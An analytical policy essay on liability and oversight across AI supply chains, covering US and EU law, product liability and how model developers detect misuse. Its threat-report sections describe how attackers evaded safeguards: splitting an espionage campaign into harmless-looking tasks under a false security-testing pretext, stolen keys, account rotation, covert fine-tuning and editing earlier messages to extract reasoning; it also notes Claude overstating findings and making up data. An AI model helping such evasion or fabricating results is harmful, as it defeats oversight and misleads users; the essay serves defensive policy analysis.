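State laws in the US largely avoid the question of modifiers by regulating a few large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

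The California law counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it applies only to a developer that used that much compute itself. Composer 2's estimated total is less than a quarter of the threshold, even with Kimi's share included, so Cursor would have no duties under the law for that model, regardless of the company's revenue.

California also has no equivalent of the one-third test. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and a large developer's own plan must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. The developer knows its models better than a regulator does, but it also has an interest in counting few modifications as substantial.

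Amendments in 2026 made New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similar to California's law, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered some companies that build on other developers' models. It included models trained on the outputs of a larger frontier model, a process called distillation, if the compute for the new model cost over $5 million. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, let the developer of a distilled model leave out the larger model's training compute when counting its own.

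Three major federal proposals were pending in December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

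Approval before release would come too early to cover most of the products built on a model. Evaluators who stay inside the model's developer could repeat their tests as scaffolds improve and inference budgets grow, but they still could not see a private change at a company like Merrow.

### Rules for modifiers or for model developers?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare three ways to reduce the risks from modified models. Lawmakers can regulate modifiers directly, require model developers to limit the risks of modification, or use other tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

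The case for regulating modifiers is that they choose the change, know its purpose, and can test the result before anyone uses it. When someone downloads a model's weights and alters them privately, the original developer may never find out, so rules for the modifier may be the only ones that apply.

But modifiers are numerous, varied and hard to find. Duties designed for a large company could drive small modifiers out, and criminals would probably ignore them. If the rules covered one in a thousand of the 900,000 models on the Hugging Face Hub, a regulator would have 900 models to check. By comparison, the EU's rules for systemic risk were expected to cover about 5 to 15 developers.

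Rules for model developers are much easier to enforce because developers are few and well funded. A safeguard that a developer builds into a model or its API can protect thousands of products. A developer that offers fine-tuning can refuse dangerous training data or test the modified model before letting anyone use it.

But developers can't foresee every change, and they lose most of their control once they publish a model's weights. Strict rules could also give them an excuse to restrict customers that compete with them. A developer's checks also wouldn't have helped with Merrow's payroll error, because examples of repaired payroll programs contain nothing that looks dangerous.

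Guidance and liability law can cover scaffolds and tools even if the law doesn't define those terms precisely. Guidance is easy to update and may help a small firm that wants to act responsibly but doesn't know how. It does little to change the behavior of a firm that doesn't care. Liability can give such a firm a reason to take care, but courts usually get involved only after someone has suffered harm.

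Williams and colleagues expect that it will be necessary to require model developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would consider adding rules for modifiers where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, but they want more research first. Putting developers first seems right because a small regulator can supervise a dozen developers far more closely than thousands of modifiers.

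The EU's one-third test fits the second part of that recommendation poorly because it measures the amount of training, not the increase in risk. A better rule for modifiers would cover anyone who distributes or sells a version of a systemic-risk model with its safeguards removed, however little compute the change took. It would not cover Larch's consultancy as long as its fine-tuning had kept the safeguards intact, which the consultancy could check by repeating the original developer's refusal tests.

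## Who is liable when a system with many makers does harm?

A company can meet every duty in the AI Act and still owe money to someone its product has harmed. Regulators enforce the Act mainly to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. The injured person usually has to find a defendant and prove a case, and both are harder when the product's parts came from several firms.

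### Carelessness, defects and promises

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The person harmed has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused a loss. A court might find that the author of Larch's test-writing skill was careless to make the script skip slow tests without telling anyone. But in many countries, people who lose money without being injured or having property damaged often can't recover it from a stranger.

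Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it took every sensible precaution. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover another party's losses from a stated cause. Larch's builder might promise to repay Merrow for any claim that results from a fault in the scaffold. Merrow then wouldn't need to prove that the builder was careless, but it could recover only as much as the builder can pay. Contracts can also shift losses to the customer. For example, JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Small companies often can't negotiate their own terms with large AI suppliers, Ian Brown warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace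 Institute, a British research body.

### Proving who caused it

Several parties can each have caused the same harm, as with Merrow's payroll error. In such a case, they would argue mostly about who had been careless.

The injured person is worse off when nobody can tell which part of the system caused the harm. Suppose it was the model, the scaffold or an add-on, each equally likely and each from a different supplier, and nobody kept the logs. In an English or American civil court, a claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Each supplier has only a one in three chance of being responsible, so the claim fails against all of them, even though one of them caused the harm. Courts have made narrow exceptions.

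Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modifier causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence that modifications are safe.

### The EU's revised product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, which left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new rules expressly include software. According to the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

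Suppose one company builds a home assistant on another company's model. After an update, the assistant turns off the heating on a January night, and an elderly customer ends up in hospital. The customer has to show that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this caused the illness.

The builder is liable as the manufacturer. It can't avoid liability by proving that the assistant worked properly when sold, because it still controls the updates. The same applies if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. The model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a component, which can include an online service that the product needs to work. But the developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the whole product, for example because the builder set no minimum temperature.

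If both companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either, and no contract can reduce that amount. The company that pays can then claim against the other, unless it is a builder that has agreed to waive this right against a small software supplier.

Manufacturers can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A model developer might argue this about behaviour that no known test would have revealed. This argument is harder to make because, according to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

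A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, also becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the risk. Neither condition depends on how much compute the change used, so an hour of fine-tuning could be enough. The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part its change didn't affect. This is hard to prove after fine-tuning a model, though it may be easy after replacing a car's brakes, because the training may have changed any of the model's weights.

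A builder's liability for an add-on depends on whether the builder consented to it. In the recitals' example, a manufacturer that presents its smart television as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, even if the owner has to download it from another company's website. But a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. A builder is therefore liable for every add-on it selects and sells as part of its product, but may not be liable for any that it merely lets customers connect.

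This seems to reward the less careful builder. Courts can partly correct for it, because they must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products when deciding whether the main product is defective. A home assistant that lets any add-on switch off the heating could be defective for that reason alone.

Developers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software.

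### Access to the evidence

The directive's rules on evidence may help people harmed by multi-supplier products more than its wider definition of a product does. Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

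The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be this difficult. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. If the hospitalised customer sues the builder but the cloud company that ran the model holds the decisive log, national law determines whether the customer can get the log.

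### Losses and countries the directive doesn't reach

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data that people use for work and property they use only for work. Lost money, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Merrow's 3,000 underpaid night workers couldn't claim under the directive, though they could still claim their wages from their employers.

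Harm during testing may also fall outside it, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of these gaps, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called for a new liability law to cover testing and development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

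Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Many were far behind around August, according to a count in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith.

| Progress by about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| First steps taken | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
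| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

More countries may have finished since, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because people generally have no claim against a company under a directive until their own country writes it into law.

The national laws may also differ more than the directive allows. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts could make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions that apply when proof is difficult, although the directive doesn't expressly let countries change the threshold for using them.

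### Google and the Character.AI case

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A Florida case tested whether product liability could extend to a company that allegedly supplied the technology inside another company's AI product. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to the complaint, he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters. The defendants were the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously developed a language model.

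In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal district court ruled on whether to dismiss the claims before trial. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the court let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google was a "component part manufacturer". According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app's design and taken a substantial part in integrating its models. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) reports that the court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

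At this stage the court had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and no trial tested them. Google denied making any part of the app in a statement quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. All the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Fortune (2026) reported that similar suits against OpenAI were still pending at the time.

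The ruling is good evidence that an AI supplier can't count on getting such a claim dismissed early. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary model developer would lose at trial, because Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A developer that sells the same API to thousands of builders takes little part in designing their products, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

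### A leak through Larch

Suppose Merrow's administrator approved Larch's ticket server in January. In March the server's author adds a field called "example record" to the form for one of its tools. Merrow has copied real payroll records into its test files. The next time Larch updates a ticket, the model fills the new field with the names, salaries and bank details of 400 employees of one of Merrow's clients, a bakery chain. The author stores a copy of every call in an online folder but has forgotten to set a password. A stranger finds the folder and downloads everything. The bakery spends €300,000 on lawyers and protecting its staff from fraud.

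The bakery can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. The directive offers little to the staff either, because it covers the destruction or corruption of data, not leaks, but they could seek compensation under EU data protection law. The bakery would sue Merrow, the only party it has a contract with, for failing to keep the records confidential. Merrow would then look for others to share the cost.

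| Party | Argument against it | Its best reply | Records that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow | It put real records in test files and never rechecked the server | The server changed after approval, with no warning | The test files; the January approval; any notice of the change |
| Server's author | It requested data it didn't need and left the folder open | The field was optional, and the free tool came with no guarantee | Dated code history; the folder's settings and access log |
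| Builder | Larch used the changed form without asking Merrow to approve it again | Merrow chose the server and could have required approval of every call | Larch's code; the session log; the text on Dana's screen |
| Model developer and consultancy | The model put bank details in an optional field | The form asked for a record, and the model had no information about the folder | The exact input and output; repeat runs on the original and fine-tuned models |
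| Marketplace | It kept listing the server after the change | The code runs on the author's computers, so it never saw the change | The listing's history; earlier complaints |

Much depends on how the form Merrow approved in January compares with the one Larch received in March. The session log on Dana's laptop should contain the March form, since it was part of the model's input. The January form survives only if somebody saved it. If the log also shows that the server sent notice of the change and Larch ignored it, the builder's position is much weaker.

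Brown cites research suggesting that the most important aid to accountability is a time-stamped copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred. Self-driving cars already keep such records. For Larch, the copy would have to include the tool descriptions and permissions as well as the model version. A copy of the system as approved in January is also needed, because the March copy alone can't show what changed.

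Merrow may recover little money even if it wins. Suppose the builder's contract limits its liability to one year's fees (€24,000), and the student who wrote the server has €5,000. If Merrow wins against both, it recovers €29,000 and bears the remaining €271,000. An indemnity for leaks through connected tools would have protected Merrow, but a builder has little reason to offer one for a server it didn't choose.

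### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criteria

Brown proposes four principles for dividing accountability along a supply chain. Transparency concerns the information each party can give the others to help them find and fix risks. Incentivisation means identifying who has the strongest reason to act, or could be given one. Efficacy means identifying who can act most effectively. The fourth principle is accountability through contracts, which can assign duties but may favour the stronger party.

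Judged by efficacy, the first candidate for liability in the Larch leak is the server's author, who could have locked the folder in a minute. The builder is also a candidate, because it could make Larch pause for every customer whenever an approved tool changes. A free tool's author has little financial reason to take care, whereas the builder could lose paying customers. The builder therefore seems the best party to make responsible for detecting changed tools, even though the author made the worst mistake. Contracts add little, because Merrow never negotiated one with the author.

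Incentives matter because people in a long supply chain can easily regard a problem as someone else's. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but thought addressing them was another person's job. The four principles help a regulator see this problem, but not decide what to do when the principles suggest holding different parties liable.

### Should liability follow control?

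Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes a simpler rule in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Whoever controlled the relevant choices should be responsible for the harm. Model developers would answer for training and release, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. The rule works well for the unlocked folder because only the server's author could set the password, and holding that author responsible gives other authors a reason to set theirs.

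The rule gives less guidance when several parties share control. The leak also depended on Merrow's test files, the model's output and a scaffold that accepted the new form. Buytaert accepts that several parties may be responsible for one incident, but the rule doesn't determine their shares or whether control includes the power to check someone else's work. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case that Brown discusses, New York's highest court held that a car company had to test the parts it assembled. Buick had bought the faulty wheel from another manufacturer but was far better placed than the driver to test it.

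The rule can also encourage companies to give up control. A company that is liable only for the add-ons it selects may stop selecting them and leave the choice to customers who know less. Companies should therefore also be liable for harm they could have prevented by keeping reasonable control, such as the ability to block a changed tool.

Sometimes nobody can find the person responsible, because an add-on's author may be known only by a username. The directive partly addresses this problem. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The rule can apply to an online marketplace, but only if consumers can buy from traders there and would reasonably think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied the product. The rule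 probably wouldn't cover a plain directory of free add-ons.

The largest gap in the rule appears when the party at fault can't pay. Under the directive, a solvent company that shares liability must pay the injured person in full, even if it controlled only a small part of what went wrong. If no solvent company is liable, the person may get nothing. Member states may set up compensation funds for such cases, but they don't have to.

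Control is therefore a better guide to how companies should divide a loss than to who should pay the injured person first. The company that sold the finished product should pay first, because the injured person can usually find it. It should then recover money from its suppliers according to what each could have prevented. It would need insurance against suppliers disappearing or going bankrupt. Customers would pay for that insurance through higher prices, and some builders would probably stop accepting add-ons from authors they couldn't identify.

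## What can the developer of the underlying model see and stop?

The developer of the underlying model can sometimes stop misuse while it is happening, whereas liability law deals with harm that has already happened. The developer can do this because a scaffold has to send the model a new request for every step. This works only if the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and not if the scaffold uses a downloaded copy.

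If Larch called the developer's own API, the developer would receive everything the scaffold sent to the model, along with the builder's payment details and the time and network address of each request. But it wouldn't know what the ticket server did with a call, whether the scaffold had also used another company's model, or that the person typing was Dana.

Larch reaches its model through a cloud company, so the developer sees even less. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data on how much each customer used the service but not the content. Channels like this can be large. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year, according to Williams and colleagues. If the developer gets only usage totals, the cloud company has to do most of the monitoring.

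Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the service doesn't keep inputs and outputs after it responds. Automatic filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back and read earlier requests.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

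The operators had built their own scaffold around Claude Code and used the Model Context Protocol to connect it to ordinary security-testing tools. The scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the system worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

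Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its filters for hacking and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

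The case is good evidence that checking requests one at a time can fail when a scaffold hides the purpose of the work. It is weaker evidence about how well the attack worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also could not see what the group did with other companies' models.

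### What later threat reports found

Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic found that the highest-risk accounts stood out less for technical skill than for orchestration, the use of software to coordinate many AI steps.

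Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker the company investigated was using methods like those of the 2025 espionage group. The table gives five of the report's cases.

| Operation, according to Anthropic | Scale | How it avoided notice or a ban |
|---|---|---|
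| One activist's attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, with access gained to at least 14 | Ran for a month on stolen API keys |
| A Russian-speaking criminal's attacks on AI companies | About 30 companies in four days | Used keys stolen from an AI vendor |
| Dating apps whose AI characters posed as people | Over 4,700 characters and at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Gave the model prompts that looked like ordinary role-play |
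| Alibaba's use of Claude's answers to train its own models | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 | Switched to a second pool of accounts after a ban |
| Moonshot's forwarding of its own customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | Spread them over 5,380 fraudulent accounts |

An API key is a secret code that the service uses to identify which customer to charge. An attacker who uses a stolen key gets free computing, and the key's owner appears to be responsible for the attacker's requests. The activist in the table also mixed their own requests with those of the keys' real owners.

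OpenAI has reported similar problems. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence campaign that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages.

These reports cover only what the companies caught, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. A rise in banned accounts could mean more misuse, better detection or both.

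### Terms that builders must pass on

The easiest policy for a developer to adopt is a contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds builders, cloud customers and the people who use builders' products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent must make sure that the agent complies, including when it acts through tools, browsers and connected systems. If Larch ran on Claude, its builder and Merrow would both be accountable to Anthropic for a harmful call to the ticket server.

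The services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 made business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by people using their apps. Customers also had to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about those apps. ConductAtlas lists a newer version dated January 2026, and a copy that a reseller held in May 2026 has the same clause on end users. Google's policy for its generative AI services, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows Google to suspend or terminate access for violations.

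The wording of the terms affects how much a builder has to do. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud required "reasonable efforts" to keep end users within the policy, so a builder with sensible checks could have met its duty even if one user broke the rules. OpenAI's clause on end users did not limit the builder's duty to reasonable efforts.

These terms help most with careless builders, and they give the developer a clear legal basis for cutting off dishonest ones. A developer can write them without any information but needs a great deal to enforce them. For example, Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the builder can put this notice in the app's interface, where Anthropic can't see it. The dating apps' instructions told the characters never to admit they were automated, but an honest role-play app might give the same instruction and display the notice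 on screen.

### Checks of identity and purpose

A developer can ask for identity documents, company records and a description of the planned use before it opens an account, or wait to ask until something looks wrong. Anthropic, for example, can require identity checks when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail them.

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts, but they work less well against a real company with a hidden owner. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to itself, that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and collected the exchanges for training. Identity checks on new accounts also don't stop someone from using a key stolen from a legitimate customer. One criminal group in the September report tricked people into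 completing genuine identity checks on imitation websites, then took over their verified sessions.

It is even harder for the developer to check who is behind a builder's account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of those customers used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. Builders can help by giving each end user a code that stays the same and attaching it to every request that user makes. The developer could then connect one person's requests without learning the person's name, though a dishonest builder could invent the codes.

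A stated purpose is even easier to get around. Larch's builder could truthfully call its product a coding assistant without knowing that Merrow had started using it to decide whom to dismiss.

### Wider access for verified users

The same request can be routine from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a security engineer and an attacker might both ask how to get past the same login page. Anthropic therefore offers a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program under its usage policy. Users who qualify can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, while everyone else keeps the standard filters.

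The strongest evidence for this approach comes from two cases in which researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and Anthropic's filters let nearly everything through. The filters were meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and the toxins could also lead to painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect a user's intent in such work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified.

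The developer needs to know the applicant's institution and project, and someone has to judge whether the two fit together. This should deter anonymous users, but it can't rule out a qualified scientist with bad intentions. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, and an applicant could be equally vague. Verified accounts also become worth stealing. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside testers and trusted-access programmes. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success.

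Independent researchers and small firms may find it hard to qualify even if their work is harmless. A developer could reduce this problem by accepting a reference from a university or an established client in place of a well-known employer.

### Detecting misuse across requests and accounts

A developer that keeps records of customers' requests can look for patterns that no single request reveals. Suppose it has one attacker for every 100,000 honest customers, and a certain kind of request, such as listing the services on a network, is twice as common from attackers. After one such request, the odds that the customer is an attacker are only 2 to 100,000. If each of twenty requests doubles the odds, they increase about a millionfold, to roughly 10 to 1.

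Real requests aren't independent clues, since an honest security tester may also make twenty in a row. But the arithmetic shows why attackers split their requests across accounts. If twenty accounts each make one of the twenty requests, the odds for each account stay at 2 to 100,000. The developer then has to connect the accounts by their payment cards, network addresses or similar prompts. Anthropic looks for such links and tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can ban the whole group.

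Pattern detection is the best of these policies for catching sustained campaigns, and it caught the 2025 espionage group. It works poorly when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. In the dating app case, Anthropic found that the deception and the payments weren't visible in any single exchange. Other companies' models suggested replies for the apps' human workers and edited the profile pictures.

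An operation may also make little use of the model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian influence campaign that set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these recruits wrote much of the centre's published material themselves. ChatGPT's records would therefore have contained only part of the campaign.

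Outsiders sometimes supply information that the developer lacks. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian activity abroad. A developer that publishes an address for such tips and has staff to follow them up can learn about harm that its own records would never show.

### Limits on fine-tuning

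When a customer fine-tunes a model over an API, the operator of the service receives every training example, so it can screen the data, test the resulting model, and limit how much the customer may train. For Larch, the host would have to do this, since the consultancy sent its payroll programs to the host.

These checks catch openly harmful data, but a determined customer may get past them. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 over an API so that it would act on harmful instructions. A filter that checks one example at a time will pass a dataset if every example looks harmless. Testing the finished model is better, though it could still miss a change that affects only unusual requests. Williams and colleagues also cite a finding that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken safeguards, so the host should test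 the consultancy's model even if it trusts the consultancy.

Limits on fine-tuning don't affect someone who trains a separate model on the original's answers. Anthropic now has Claude return a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training a copy. Anthropic found that such copies can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers contain little on dangerous subjects, and that its safeguards don't carry over to them.

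### Rules on which scaffolds may connect

Anthropic's policy prohibits unauthorised services that resell access to Claude, including those that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. A builder can still write its own scaffold and pay for the API. Anthropic's reasons are partly commercial, because an automated scaffold can use far more computing than a subscription is priced for.

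To enforce the rule, the developer has to know which scaffold is calling the model, and it can often tell from the prompts and tool descriptions. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek checked incoming requests for identifying strings of text and forwarded some requests from outside coding tools to Claude. But the builder of a hostile scaffold can copy the strings of an approved one.

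A list of approved scaffolds wouldn't have stopped the 2025 espionage campaign, because the operators used Anthropic's own Claude Code and built their scaffold around it. Attackers can also download hacking scaffolds that work with many models. Approving scaffolds by name would therefore burden honest builders more than attackers.

Restricting what every scaffold can do may work better. For its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a longer conversation. Attackers had been editing this earlier text to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic can apply this restriction without knowing who is calling or why, but it could interfere with legitimate scaffolds that shorten old messages to save space. It also doesn't stop attackers who only want the model's ordinary answers.

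### Suspension

A developer that finds misuse can warn the customer, slow its requests, restrict some features or close the account. If the account belongs to a single attacker, the developer needs only good evidence about that account to close it. But closing a builder's account cuts off everyone who uses the builder's products, so the developer also needs to know which user was responsible. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend one end user and could step in if the customer didn't do so promptly.

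Suspending accounts works best against people who would struggle to get another one. Well-funded groups often return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic reports that the operator returned within days and rerouted biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The ban delayed the operator, but the research continued.

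When an attacker uses a stolen key, suspending access stops both the attacker and the customer who owns the key. The developer can limit the damage by cancelling that key and issuing a new one, if it can reach the owner quickly.

### Sharing warnings between developers

If an attacker banned by one developer moves to another, a warning would help the second developer. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps because the apps also used those companies' models, and it published some of the web domains involved. It separately gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their store reviews.

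| Information | Example | How another developer could use it | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method | Attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks | To improve its filters | Small, if the warning names nobody |
| Technical traces | Web domains and network addresses | To search its own records | Some addresses count as personal data |
| Account details | Email address or payment card | To find the same customer | Privacy law; errors that spread between companies |
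| Conversations | Full inputs and outputs | To study the attack | Privacy, confidentiality and trade secrets |

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating prices or dividing up customers, but developers can warn each other about attacks without doing either. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among developers to ban everyone on a shared list is riskier, because they could use it to exclude a competitor. It would be safer for each company to investigate warnings and decide for itself whether to ban someone.

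The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies further protection when they shared signs of a cyberattack, if they first removed personal information they knew to be unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse in the autumn of 2025 and renewed it only temporarily, so companies can't rely on it for long-term plans. The law was written for cyberattacks and wouldn't clearly cover fake dating profiles or research on biological viruses.

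EU data protection law lets a company share personal data if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own rights don't outweigh. The law gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. The company may share only what it needs to, and the law is stricter about data on criminal offences. Developers could compare coded versions of email addresses instead of exchanging customer lists, but a code that singles out one person can count as personal data.

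A contract can also let the developer warn others about abuse. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let it share information about abusive content after suspending or terminating a customer, if sharing it was reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. A clause like this should also require the company to send a correction to everyone it warned if the suspension turns out to be a mistake.

### Surveillance, mistakes and rivals

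This monitoring means a private company may read its customers' work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. It also described material from people who had never chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had forwarded these people's requests without telling them, and one engineer's requests contained internal code and working passwords.

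Developers can reply that software does most of the screening and that investigators need to read only what it flags. They can also delete records after a fixed period. The reply is reasonable for sustained hacking, where the potential harm is great and the pattern is fairly distinctive, but weaker for a broad search based on where people work. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to insist on zero data retention, but the virology platform's operator also had good reasons and used it to hide content. A fair compromise would be to offer zero retention only to customers who verify their identity and agree to monitor their own users.

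A developer can wrongly suspend an account even when the evidence is strong. If the odds that each suspicious account is breaking the rules are 10 to 1, a developer that closed them all would close about 9% of them by mistake. If one of those belonged to Larch's builder, every company that relied on Larch could lose it overnight. Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to keep emergency suspensions narrow, and its *Usage Policies* let customers contest mistakes.

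An appeal does little for a business that has to close while it waits for a decision. OpenAI's agreement also limited most damages to the fees a customer had paid in the previous year and generally excluded lost profits. Developers should therefore restrict a builder's account before closing it, unless the delay would seriously endanger others, and have a person decide urgent appeals within a day.

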